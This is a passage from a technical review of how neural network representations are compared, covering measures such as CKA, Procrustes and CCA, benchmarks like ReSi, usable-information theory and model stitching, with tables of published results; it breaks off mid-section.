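If difficult tasks leave fewer possible solutions, a stricter training requirement should make networks more alike. One such requirement is adversarial robustness, the ability to classify an image correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause an error. Jones and colleagues had earlier found that robust classifiers trained on ImageNet were highly similar, even across architectures.

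*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four measures and two further datasets. On ImageNet, similarity increased with robustness on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure, a variant of neighbour overlap, rose consistently. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less on average as robustness increased. A stricter requirement, such as robustness, can therefore make representations more alike, but how much depends on the data and the measure.

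Shared training data could also explain much of the similarity, because many large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much training data each pair shared. CKA rose with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, but there were some exceptions among networks trained to reconstruct images.

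Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the data the same. They made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, then labelled them by different combinations of these attributes. Networks whose labels had more attributes in common were more similar. Shared data and shared tasks can therefore both increase similarity. The experiments do not show how much each contributes in large models, because the networks were small and every pair shared an architecture. Even the pairs with no training examples in common usually drew their data from the same collection, so they still learned from data with similar statistics.

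*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that even untrained vision networks share some structure when they process the same images. But this structure differed strongly from what trained networks share, and it predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques much less accurately (an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for trained networks). Image properties and network design are therefore unlikely to explain all the agreement between trained models.

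Researchers can't easily tell whether similarities between the largest models come from shared training data or from the world that the data describe. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports convergence, acknowledges that models this large can't be trained on completely independent data. It cites agreement between vision and language models, whose training data have little direct overlap, but calls fully separating the two explanations an open question. Photographs and captions on the web also reflect the same human choices about what to photograph and describe, so different modalities are not fully independent evidence about the world.

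Two philosophical papers more directly question the inference from agreement between models to convergence on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align across modalities, but objects that representations can't converge to the probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument partly avoids this objection, because it shows models agreeing on dot products that depend on the distribution.

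*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network responds the same way to dogs and to some foxes that look like dogs, correlations alone do not settle whether it represents dogs and sometimes makes mistakes, or represents the wider category of dogs and dog-like foxes. Even perfect agreement between two networks would not settle this question for either one. The paper recommends studying what a representation does in a task, which similarity scores do not measure.

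## Testing the measures on networks with known differences

CKA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap often disagree about how similar two networks are, and there is no true similarity score to check them against. Two networks can differ in accuracy, in which inputs they get wrong, in the features they rely on or in how they respond to unusual inputs, and one number can't capture all of these differences. Researchers therefore test a measure on networks that differ in a way they have established by other means, and check whether its scores track that difference.

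In ReSi, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to establish how similar representations should be. In grounding by prediction, researchers expect networks that give different outputs to have different representations. In grounding by design, they train groups of networks in different ways and expect networks to resemble others in their own group more than those in other groups. The 2019 layer-matching test uses grounding by design because it assumes that layers at the same depth are the most similar.

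### Random seeds and deleted components

Ding and colleagues borrowed two requirements from statistical testing. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't matter (specificity). They tested linear CKA, projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes on a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer for text, with 768 neurons per layer.

The specificity test used five pairs of BERT networks whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all random choices in a training run. A good measure was expected to place each layer close to its counterpart in the other network. Projection-weighted CCA placed layer 7 further from its counterpart than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distinguished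 a change of layer from a change of seed only when the layers were four or five steps apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted more and more principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest. To see how much damage this did, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives the layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detectable once a measure gave a larger distance between the original and reduced layers than between two networks trained with different seeds. In BERT's last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

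| Measure | Share of components gone when the damage became detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore detected the damage only when about 23 of the 768 components were left. Ding and colleagues attribute this to CKA's emphasis on the largest singular values, which hides moderate differences in the smaller ones. They argue that CCA instead gives too much weight to unimportant components. In their account, a different seed mainly adds noise to these components, while successive layers of one network pass them on. Procrustes gives small components more weight than CKA does, but less than CCA does.

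### Scores against functional differences

These first tests rest on intuition about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues then replaced the intuition with a measured difference in performance:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as seed, depth or number of deleted components.
2. Measure how well each one performs, for example by the accuracy of a probe, and take the best as the reference.
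3. For every other representation, record how far its performance falls short of the reference and how far away the measure places it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

They used the best-performing network as the reference because a poor one may differ from good networks and differ even more from other poor networks, which make different mistakes. The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers when they tested more than one.

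| What varied | Functional difference | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and depth | probe for matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and depth | probe for film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted components | probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
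| Smaller BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Smaller BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed and depth | probe for 100 classes of photographs | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed and depth | probe for photographed house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: seed | accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

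Projection-weighted CCA has no scores for the ResNets because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs. Procrustes clearly led in at most one row, but its advantage is that it was never far behind the leader. Averaged over the language tests, it scored 0.58, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and projection-weighted CCA at 0.54.

The test with misleading sentence pairs tells us the most about differences between seeds. It used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned (trained further) with a different random seed to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures used only activations for ordinary sentences, yet their distances partly predicted these failures. Some of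 the variation between seeds therefore reflects real differences in function, which a measure that ignores this variation would miss.

The layer mattered as much as the measure. In layers 6 and 7, all three correlations were between 0.62 and 0.66. In layer 12, the correlation was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA and 0.47 for Procrustes, but only 0.19 for CKA.

No measure did well when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. They offer these tests as a challenge for new measures.

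### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi covers far more ground. Its 14 architectures include seven image classifiers, three language models and four graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, such as papers that cite each other. Klabunde and colleagues trained or fine-tuned them on seven datasets and compared their last hidden layers, except in the test that compares layers. The six tests ask whether a measure's scores follow these differences:

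- Accuracy: among ten networks that differ only in their seed, pairs with a larger gap in accuracy should be less similar.
- Outputs: among the same ten, pairs that disagree more on individual inputs should be less similar.
- Random labels: networks trained with the same share of randomised labels should be more similar than networks trained with different shares.
- Shortcuts: the training data contain an artificial feature that gives away the label, and networks for which it was equally reliable should be more similar.
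- Augmentation: networks whose training inputs were altered to the same degree should be more similar.
- Layer order: within one network, layers should be less similar the further apart they are.

The measures' ranks varied widely, and none was best in all three domains. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used measure, did best for vision, and neighbour-based measures also did well for graphs. Jaccard similarity divides the number of neighbours two networks share by the number that appear on either network's list. If two lists of ten have five inputs in common, neighbour overlap is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' result, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

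The next table gives results for BERT on film reviews and then for ResNet18 on photographs in 100 classes. The accuracy, output and layer-order tests use rank correlations. The other three tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. For random scores, the area is about equal to the share of same-group pairs, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five groups of five.

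| Test (BERT / ResNet18) | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
| Outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.36 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
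| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

Projection-weighted CCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly, although it had failed Ding and colleagues' specificity test on BERT. The results are compatible because the layer-order test only compares layers within the same network. If a network's layers pass on their small components from one to the next, as Ding and colleagues suppose, a measure that weights these components heavily will do well within a network and badly between networks.

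The accuracy test provides little evidence about any of the measures. Ten networks form only 45 pairs, and even if those pairs were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The pairs are not independent, because each network appears in nine of them. The strong shortcut results for ResNet18 don't help to choose between these measures either, since all five passed almost perfectly.

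Small decisions about preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of measure. In the random-label test on BERT, Procrustes scored 0.86 without normalisation and 0.49 with it. The overall size of the activations evidently helped to distinguish these groups, and normalising removed that information.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour-based measures for graphs, Jaccard similarity for vision, and linear CKA or distance correlation for language. Distance correlation, like linear CKA, is the cosine between two centered tables of distances, but it uses plain distances instead of squared ones, so large distances dominate it less. These recommendations are based on averages over all six tests. A measure can have the best average and still fail one test, so the results for the relevant test are more useful to someone interested in only one kind of difference.

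### Comparing whole networks

Most measures compare one layer with one other layer, but accuracy and outputs belong to the whole network. *From Layers to Networks* tries to compare whole networks using the random walks with which it rewrites CKA. For each network, it multiplies the transition matrices of several layers. The product describes a walker that moves between inputs, taking one step in each layer in turn. The walker is more likely to get from one input to another if they are linked by a chain of inputs in which each step joins two that the corresponding layer represents as similar. AD-CKA then applies CKA to the two networks' products, and AD-DistCorr applies distance correlation instead.

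The gain was large on some ReSi tests. For BERT on film reviews, AD-CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with differences in accuracy, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA and 0.35 for the best of ReSi's 24 measures. For SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, AD-DistCorr had a correlation of 0.74 with differences in outputs, compared with 0.57 for the best of the 24.

These results did not hold on the other language dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. AD-CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.09 for BERT and 0.02 for SmolLM2, and AD-DistCorr's correlation with SmolLM2's output differences was −0.34. The choice of layers is another reason for caution. If that choice depended on the test results, the comparison favours the new method, because the single-layer measures did not allow the same flexibility. For BERT, the new method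 combined five layers spread over the whole depth in the accuracy test but only the last two in the output test, and the selection also changed with the architecture.

Ding and colleagues' challenge tests are a fairer trial, because the method used all eight layers of the smaller BERT there. AD-CKA reached 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numerical reasoning, while the best earlier averages over layers were 0.24 and 0.12. But some single layers had done better than those averages, with projection-weighted CCA reaching 0.35 on antonyms and CKA reaching 0.26 on numerical reasoning, both at layer 6. Combining layers therefore beat every single layer on antonyms but not on numerical reasoning. The paper uses at most eight layers, because the product of many transition matrices approaches a uniform matrix, which contains no information.

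### Behaviour and model families

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared similarity measures on 19 vision models, some untrained. Neuroscientists often infer from a high similarity score that a model and a brain area serve the same function, so Bo and colleagues wanted to know which measures give higher scores to models that behave similarly. They used 20 image collections, including silhouettes, restyled photographs, faces and flowers. For each collection, they trained a linear readout on every model's activations, mainly from the layer before the output. They then compared the readouts' answers on new images in several ways, such as whether two models confused the same classes or failed on the same images.

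The statistic d′ quantifies how well a measure separates two groups of models. It is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models very well, with a d′ of 3.73, while CCA and linear predictivity scored only 0.57 and 0.55. Linear predictivity does badly because its map is so flexible that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones. Soft matching was best at separating architectures, with a d′ of 1.61.

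Behaviour followed training much more than architecture. Even the weakest behavioural measure separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of 1.68, while the best one reached only 0.61 for convolutional networks against transformers. The behavioural measures also agreed with each other more than the representational ones did, with an average correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.58. Bo and colleagues take this as a reason to trust behaviour as the standard. The correlations between representational and behavioural similarity were:

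| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The untrained models probably explain part of this ranking. They behave very differently from trained ones, so any measure that sets them apart will correlate with behaviour, even if it doesn't show which trained models behave alike. The three measures at the top of the table were also the best at separating trained from untrained models. Repeating the analysis on trained models alone would show how much of the correlation remains.

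Wu and colleagues instead judged measures by how well they separated 35 trained vision models into six families, defined by architecture and whether training used labels. They used 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. RSA separated the families best, with an average d′ of 3.95, followed by soft matching (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear predictivity (2.02). Soft matching and Procrustes were almost level, at 0.899 and 0.898, on a second statistic that ignores the spread of the scores and measures how often a same-family pair scores higher than a mixed one. Wu and colleagues did not test CKA.

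The two studies rank the measures differently because they use different criteria. Wu and colleagues' test gives a high score to measures that respond strongly to architecture. In Bo and colleagues' tests, architecture hardly affected behaviour, so responding strongly to it does little to raise a measure's score and may lower it. Soft matching, for example, separated architectures well in both studies but was not among the three measures that agreed best with behaviour. Linear predictivity did poorly by both standards, so its weakness at telling models apart is the most secure finding of the two studies.

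Both standards rest on assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the expectation that model families form separate clusters is a human intuition, and that models from different families may converge. If two families did learn the same representation, a measure that correctly showed this would score lower.

### What the tests assume

Tests based on outputs assume that a difference in outputs shows up in the layer under comparison. But a classifier's outputs also depend on its final weights, so two networks can have identical activations in the last hidden layer and still produce different outputs. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction tests can't separate the effect of the activations from that of the final weights. Two networks can also have different activations but the same outputs, for example when one is a reparameterisation of the other.

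Accuracy is an especially coarse standard. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time have the same accuracy, yet they disagree on 20% of the inputs if they never fail on the same ones. A good measure would detect this difference, and the accuracy test would penalize it for doing so. Comparing individual outputs avoids this problem, which may be why most correlations in ReSi's BERT results were higher for outputs than for accuracy.

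Bo and colleagues' readouts also rest on the assumption that later stages use a layer through weighted sums of its neurons. They note that a readout relying on only a few neurons could favour other measures, because it would then matter which neurons carry the information. They don't expect representation and behaviour always to match. They mainly want a measure to avoid giving a high similarity score when behaviour differs a lot.

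The tests have conflicting requirements for differences between seeds. A measure should ignore these differences in the layer-matching test and Ding and colleagues' specificity test, but detect them in the test with misleading sentences and ReSi's first two tests. No measure can fully do both. CKA tends to miss small differences, which helps it in the first group of tests and hurts it in the second.

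ReSi's group tests rely on a weaker assumption, that the deliberate change in training alters the representation more than a new seed does. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks' performance followed the intended pattern, but the activations may not follow it. The assumption is doubtful for random labels. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that memorise shuffled labels resemble each other very little, so two of them may be less similar than two networks from neighbouring groups. The test would then penalise a measure that correctly detected this.

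### Which measure for which question

The results support different measures for different purposes:

| Question | Measures with the best record | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers correspond in two networks trained from different seeds? | linear CKA | the tests assume that depth determines the match |
| Has compression removed small directions that a task needs? | projection-weighted CCA, Procrustes | projection-weighted CCA needs more inputs than neurons |
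| Will fine-tuned copies of one model differ on unusual inputs? | projection-weighted CCA, Procrustes | the correlation is moderate and nearly vanishes if pretraining differs too |
| Do two vision models behave alike? | Procrustes, linear CKA | untrained models may account for much of the correlation |
| Do two vision models belong to the same family? | RSA, soft matching | Wu and colleagues did not test CKA |

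Procrustes is a sensible first choice when the kind of difference is unknown, because it rarely did badly. Reporting CKA as well helps locate a difference. If CKA is high and Procrustes is clearly lower, the networks probably match in their largest directions and differ in smaller ones.

Comparing outputs directly is better if the only question is whether two networks give the same answers on the available inputs. Similarity measures are useful for finding differences that those outputs don't reveal, such as the failures on misleading sentences.

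Because the rankings change with architecture, dataset and layer, a published benchmark is only a rough guide to a new comparison. Researchers can run their own small test by choosing two training conditions that differ in the way they want to detect, then training several networks with different seeds under each. If pairs from different conditions score no lower than pairs from the same condition, the measure can't detect that difference in those networks, and a high score between two other models is no evidence that the difference is absent.

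## What similarity says about information that can be read out

Researchers often take a high similarity score to mean that two layers hold the same information. This claim could mean that both layers contain the information in some form, that a simple decoder could extract it from both, or that both networks use it.

In the four-input example, X contains information that a linear decoder can't read out. Suppose the task is to tell inputs 1 and 4 from inputs 2 and 3. X contains the answer, because its four activation vectors all differ. But no weighted sum of its two neurons correlates with the answer, so the best linear prediction is the same number for every input. A decoder that multiplies the two neurons gets every input right, and the second neuron of G gives the answer directly. Even when a linear decoder can read information out, the network may not use it. A linear decoder can tell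 inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4 in X, but the network doesn't use this distinction if its later layers give X's second neuron zero weight.

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, concerns only the first claim, and it is nearly useless for comparing layers without randomness. If each of 1,000 equally likely inputs has its own activation vector, the mutual information between input and layer is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether or not the network is trained. In the example, it is 2 bits for X, R, E, G and H, and 1 bit for T. For inputs that vary continuously, it is usually infinite. Adding noise to the activations or sorting them into bins makes it finite, but its value then depends on the noise level or bin width.

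### CKA as agreement between readouts

Linear decoders give a more useful comparison. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that CKA and CCA both measure how well linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many tasks. Their calculation starts from centered activations:

1. Choose a task z, a list with one target number for each of the n inputs.
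2. Find the readout weights w that maximise zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀPw. The first term is large when the readout Xw points in the same direction as the target. The second is a penalty with P = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The number a sets the cost of large readout values, and b sets the cost of large weights.
3. The solution is w = P⁻¹Xᵀz/n. The readout is therefore K_X z, with K_X = XP⁻¹Xᵀ/n.
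4. Do the same for Y. The agreement on this task is the dot product of the two readouts, zᵀK_X K_Y z.
5. Average over tasks. If the targets of different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average is tr(K_X K_Y).

Different penalties give different measures:

| Measure | a | b | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | average agreement, normalised |
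| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0 | average agreement, normalised |
| GULP, a distance based on prediction | 1 | λ | average squared difference between readouts |
| Centered kernel distance | 0 | number of neurons | average squared difference between readouts |
| Effective number of shared dimensions | 0 | tr(C²)/tr(C) | average agreement, not normalised |

Normalising means dividing by the square root of the product of each layer's average agreement with itself. The CCA row assumes equally wide layers with invertible covariance matrices. With a = 1 and b = λ, the readout is ridge regression, which fits the target by least squares while penalising large weights.

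With CKA's penalty, each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target, and nothing corrects the size of the resulting readout. If b is 1 in the example, the readout from X reproduces the stronger distinction at four times its correct size and the weaker one at its correct size, while the readout from E reproduces both correctly. For targets of length one, the agreements between the two readouts are 4 and 1. Their sum, 5, divided by √17 × √2 gives 0.857, the CKA score of X and E. With CCA's penalty, both layers give the same least-squares readout on every task, so they score 1.

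The choice between CKA and CCA is therefore partly a choice about which readouts count as easy. Harvey and colleagues liken b to the resources needed to build and maintain strong connections between brain cells. A trained network may already have built the strong connections needed to read out a low-variance direction, in which case CKA underweights that direction.

### What the average hides

X and T have a CKA of 0.97, but the readout of the weaker distinction is perfect from X and zero for every input from T. This difference on one task barely affects the average.

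The tasks in the average also differ from real ones because their targets are uncorrelated across inputs, so two nearly identical photographs are no more likely to share an answer than two unrelated ones. With 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs, a least-squares readout explains only about 1% of such a target's variance on average. The proof also covers other families of tasks, so a researcher can average over the tasks of interest instead. The average agreement is then tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_z is the average of zzᵀ over those tasks.

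Harvey and colleagues also calculate the highest and lowest possible agreement between readouts, which for targets of length one are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). If two layers have one neuron each and the neurons correlate at 0.5, the agreement with CCA's penalty is 0.375 on the best task and −0.125 on the worst, where the two readouts are negatively correlated. Two readouts can also agree and both be wrong, so training a probe on each layer is a better way to find out whether both support a particular task.

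### What Procrustes distance guarantees

Let d be the Procrustes distance between two layers whose matrices K_X and K_Y both have trace 1, after applying the penalty's normalisation to the activations. Let D² be the average squared difference between their readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that

d⁴/γ ≤ D² ≤ (4d² − d⁴)/γ

where γ is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It is at least 2 for layers that differ.

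A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts differ little on average. The reverse holds only when γ is small. Suppose each layer spreads its variance equally over 100 directions, and the two layers have no direction in common. Procrustes distance is then at its maximum (d² = 2), but D² is only 0.02, because each layer reproduces any one target very weakly. Normalised agreement would show the difference, since the CKA of these layers is 0.

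The two distances can rank layers differently despite the guarantee. With CKA's penalty, E is closer to X than T is when measured by d² (0.10 versus 0.21), but farther when measured by D² (0.18 versus 0.08). The guarantee also doesn't cover each individual task, since a task may depend on a direction too weak to affect the distance.

### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build their comparison on an idea that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Usable information depends on a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(z|X) be the lowest average prediction loss that any decoder in V can reach on task z from layer X, and H_V(z) the lowest loss without access to the layer. The usable information is the difference:

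I_V(X→z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|X)

The loss is cross-entropy, which is higher when a decoder gives less probability to the correct answer. If any decoder is allowed, usable information equals mutual information. The table gives usable information in bits for three tasks in the example.

| Inputs to separate | X, linear | G, linear | T, linear | X or G, any decoder | T, any decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
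| 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Almudévar and Ortega call two layers functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. "Functional" here refers to what a decoder could extract, though researchers more often use the term to mean that two networks give the same outputs. Two layers can meet this definition even if the later layers of their networks use the information differently or ignore it.

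They call two layers representationally similar if the same holds when the task is to recover the input itself. This is the most demanding task possible, and similarity on it guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer is a fixed function of the input. When decoders are restricted to a family V, if a permitted map turns X into exactly Y, then applying that map followed by any decoder for Y gives a decoder for X. Everything decodable from Y is therefore decodable from X, provided V includes such combinations. If a second permitted map turns Y into exactly X, everything decodable from X is also decodable from Y under the same condition.

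The reverse does not hold, because a task may need only part of what the layers represent. If the task is to separate inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4, X and H are functionally similar even though their CKA is only 0.17.

The guarantee also requires exact reconstruction. T can reconstruct 80% of the variance in X and still fails completely on the weaker distinction. For practical use, Almudévar and Ortega calculate the share of variance that each layer can reconstruct in the other and take the lower of the two. The permitted maps strongly affect this score:

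| Layer compared with X | Rotation only | Rotation and isotropic scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (first neuron halved) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| T (second neuron deleted) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Allowing a larger family of decoders cannot lower a layer's score, but it can change which layer scores higher. So a claim that two layers "have the same information" is incomplete without a description of the decoders allowed.

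Almudévar and Ortega tested these relations on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. In fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91) closely followed the reconstruction score for rotation and scaling, while SVCCA followed it less closely (0.65). Almudévar and Ortega present these measures as proxies for usable information, not exact estimates.

### Stitching two networks together

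Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it as a way to compare networks in 2021. Stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can work with another network's activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Freeze both networks. Keep the first network, the sender, up to one layer, and keep the second network, the receiver, from one layer onwards.
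2. Connect them with a small trainable map, usually a linear map plus a constant. In a convolutional network, the same map mixes the channels at every image position. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token.
3. Train only the map, so that the combined network gives the correct labels.
4. Measure the combined network's accuracy on new inputs and divide it by the receiver's own accuracy.

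Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task in different ways lost little accuracy when stitched together. They took this as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

Almudévar and Ortega give the result a more precise meaning. The usable information about the task that the receiver's layer adds to the sender's equals the loss of the best stitched network minus the receiver's own loss, or zero if the stitched network does better. The decoders here are the receiver's fixed later layers, with or without one of the permitted maps in front.

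Success in one direction doesn't show that two representations contain the same information, because the sender may contain everything the receiver needs and more. X can replace T without loss on any task that T supports, but not the reverse. In the tests on image classifiers, accuracy often differed greatly between the two directions.

Stitching can also succeed when the representations are otherwise dissimilar. Almudévar and Ortega found many pairs of layers that kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy when stitched, even though they reconstructed each other poorly. In the fully connected networks, CKA rose and fell with the reconstruction score, so stitching can probably succeed even when CKA is low. This fits the theory, because a classifier's later layers need only the information that separates the classes.

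Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, reported that activations from late layers of small ResNets worked surprisingly well as input to much earlier layers of another network. They still regarded stitching as a meaningful comparison, because representations that serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information.

### Networks that stitch despite using different cues

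Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, challenged this conclusion with coloured images of handwritten digits. They trained the sender to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit, and the receiver to do the opposite. Then they trained the map on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone, although the two networks had learned to rely on different cues.

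The sender might still have passed on some information about the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They fed plain coloured squares to a colour network and stitched it to a receiver trained on grey digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task. They then replaced the sender with random vectors grouped into ten clusters, one for each class, and this also worked.

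Further experiments used larger networks:

- Clustered noise stitched into an ImageNet classifier failed before the first two blocks (below 5%) but reached 97% before the third and 100% at later points. The classifier's own accuracy on photographs was 76%.
- An ImageNet network for ten classes, stitched into the final layer of a birdsong classifier, reached 88%, compared with 78% for the classifier on birdsong. At earlier layers, it fell short of that baseline.
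- A digit network stitched to itself learned to label each 7 as an 8, each 8 as a 9 and so on, especially at later layers.

The self-stitching result shows most directly what the map can do. If the sender groups inputs into well-separated clusters, the map can move each cluster to the region that the receiver classifies as the desired label. Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added noise that blurred the clusters. Stitching also sometimes failed, as when a network trained on photographs with altered textures reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet classifier.

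Unlike normal practice, most of these experiments train the map on a task the receiver never learned, which shows how much the map can do by itself. The first colour experiment is closer to a normal comparison, and it is the stronger warning. CKA might not do better on the same images. If both networks reduce each image to its class and keep all classes equally far apart, their similarity matrices are proportional and CKA is 1, even if the networks rely on different cues. Images with randomly combined colours and digits would reveal the difference.

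*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a control, to measure unwanted learning by the map. But this control would not catch the colour network, because that network's activations separate the classes well.

### Fitting the map to the activations

Direct matching trains the map without labels by minimising the distance between the translated sender activations and the receiver's own activations for the same inputs. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. A researcher can then report the remaining distance or the stitched network's accuracy.

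Balogh and Jelasity compared both ways of training the map on ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between networks, and checked whether each layer was most similar to itself within its own network. Random guessing would pick the right layer 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

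| Measure | Same network, ResNet / transformer | Other network, ResNet / transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching, map trained on the task | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Stitching, map fitted to activations | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Distance left after fitting the map | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% / 100% | 19% / 18% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% / 100% | 13% / 8% |

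With a map trained on the task, some layers scored as more similar to other layers than to themselves. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. In most cases, the detector could tell the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was accurate. The map was producing unusual activations that still led the receiver to the right labels. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classed the activations as normal.

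Direct matching also did well in a test like Ding and colleagues', which compares a measure's scores with differences in probe accuracy. Its stitched accuracy had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 with those differences across three image datasets and both architectures. Procrustes was less reliable than in the original tests. For transformers trained on photographed house numbers, its scores were not significantly related to probe accuracy in the test that varied seed and depth. This weakens the case for Procrustes as a default, at least for vision transformers.

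Networks that rely on different cues can still appear similar when the stitching map is fitted to activations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy with a different seed, a network with self-supervised pretraining, and one trained on images where a coloured pixel indicated the class. In deep layers, even the pixel-trained network appeared highly similar to the classifier, whether they trained the map on labels, on the receiver's outputs or on its activations. The map can learn to associate a certain pixel with cat-like activations if the two always occur together in the training images.

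Their remedy uses inputs that the sender can't tell apart:

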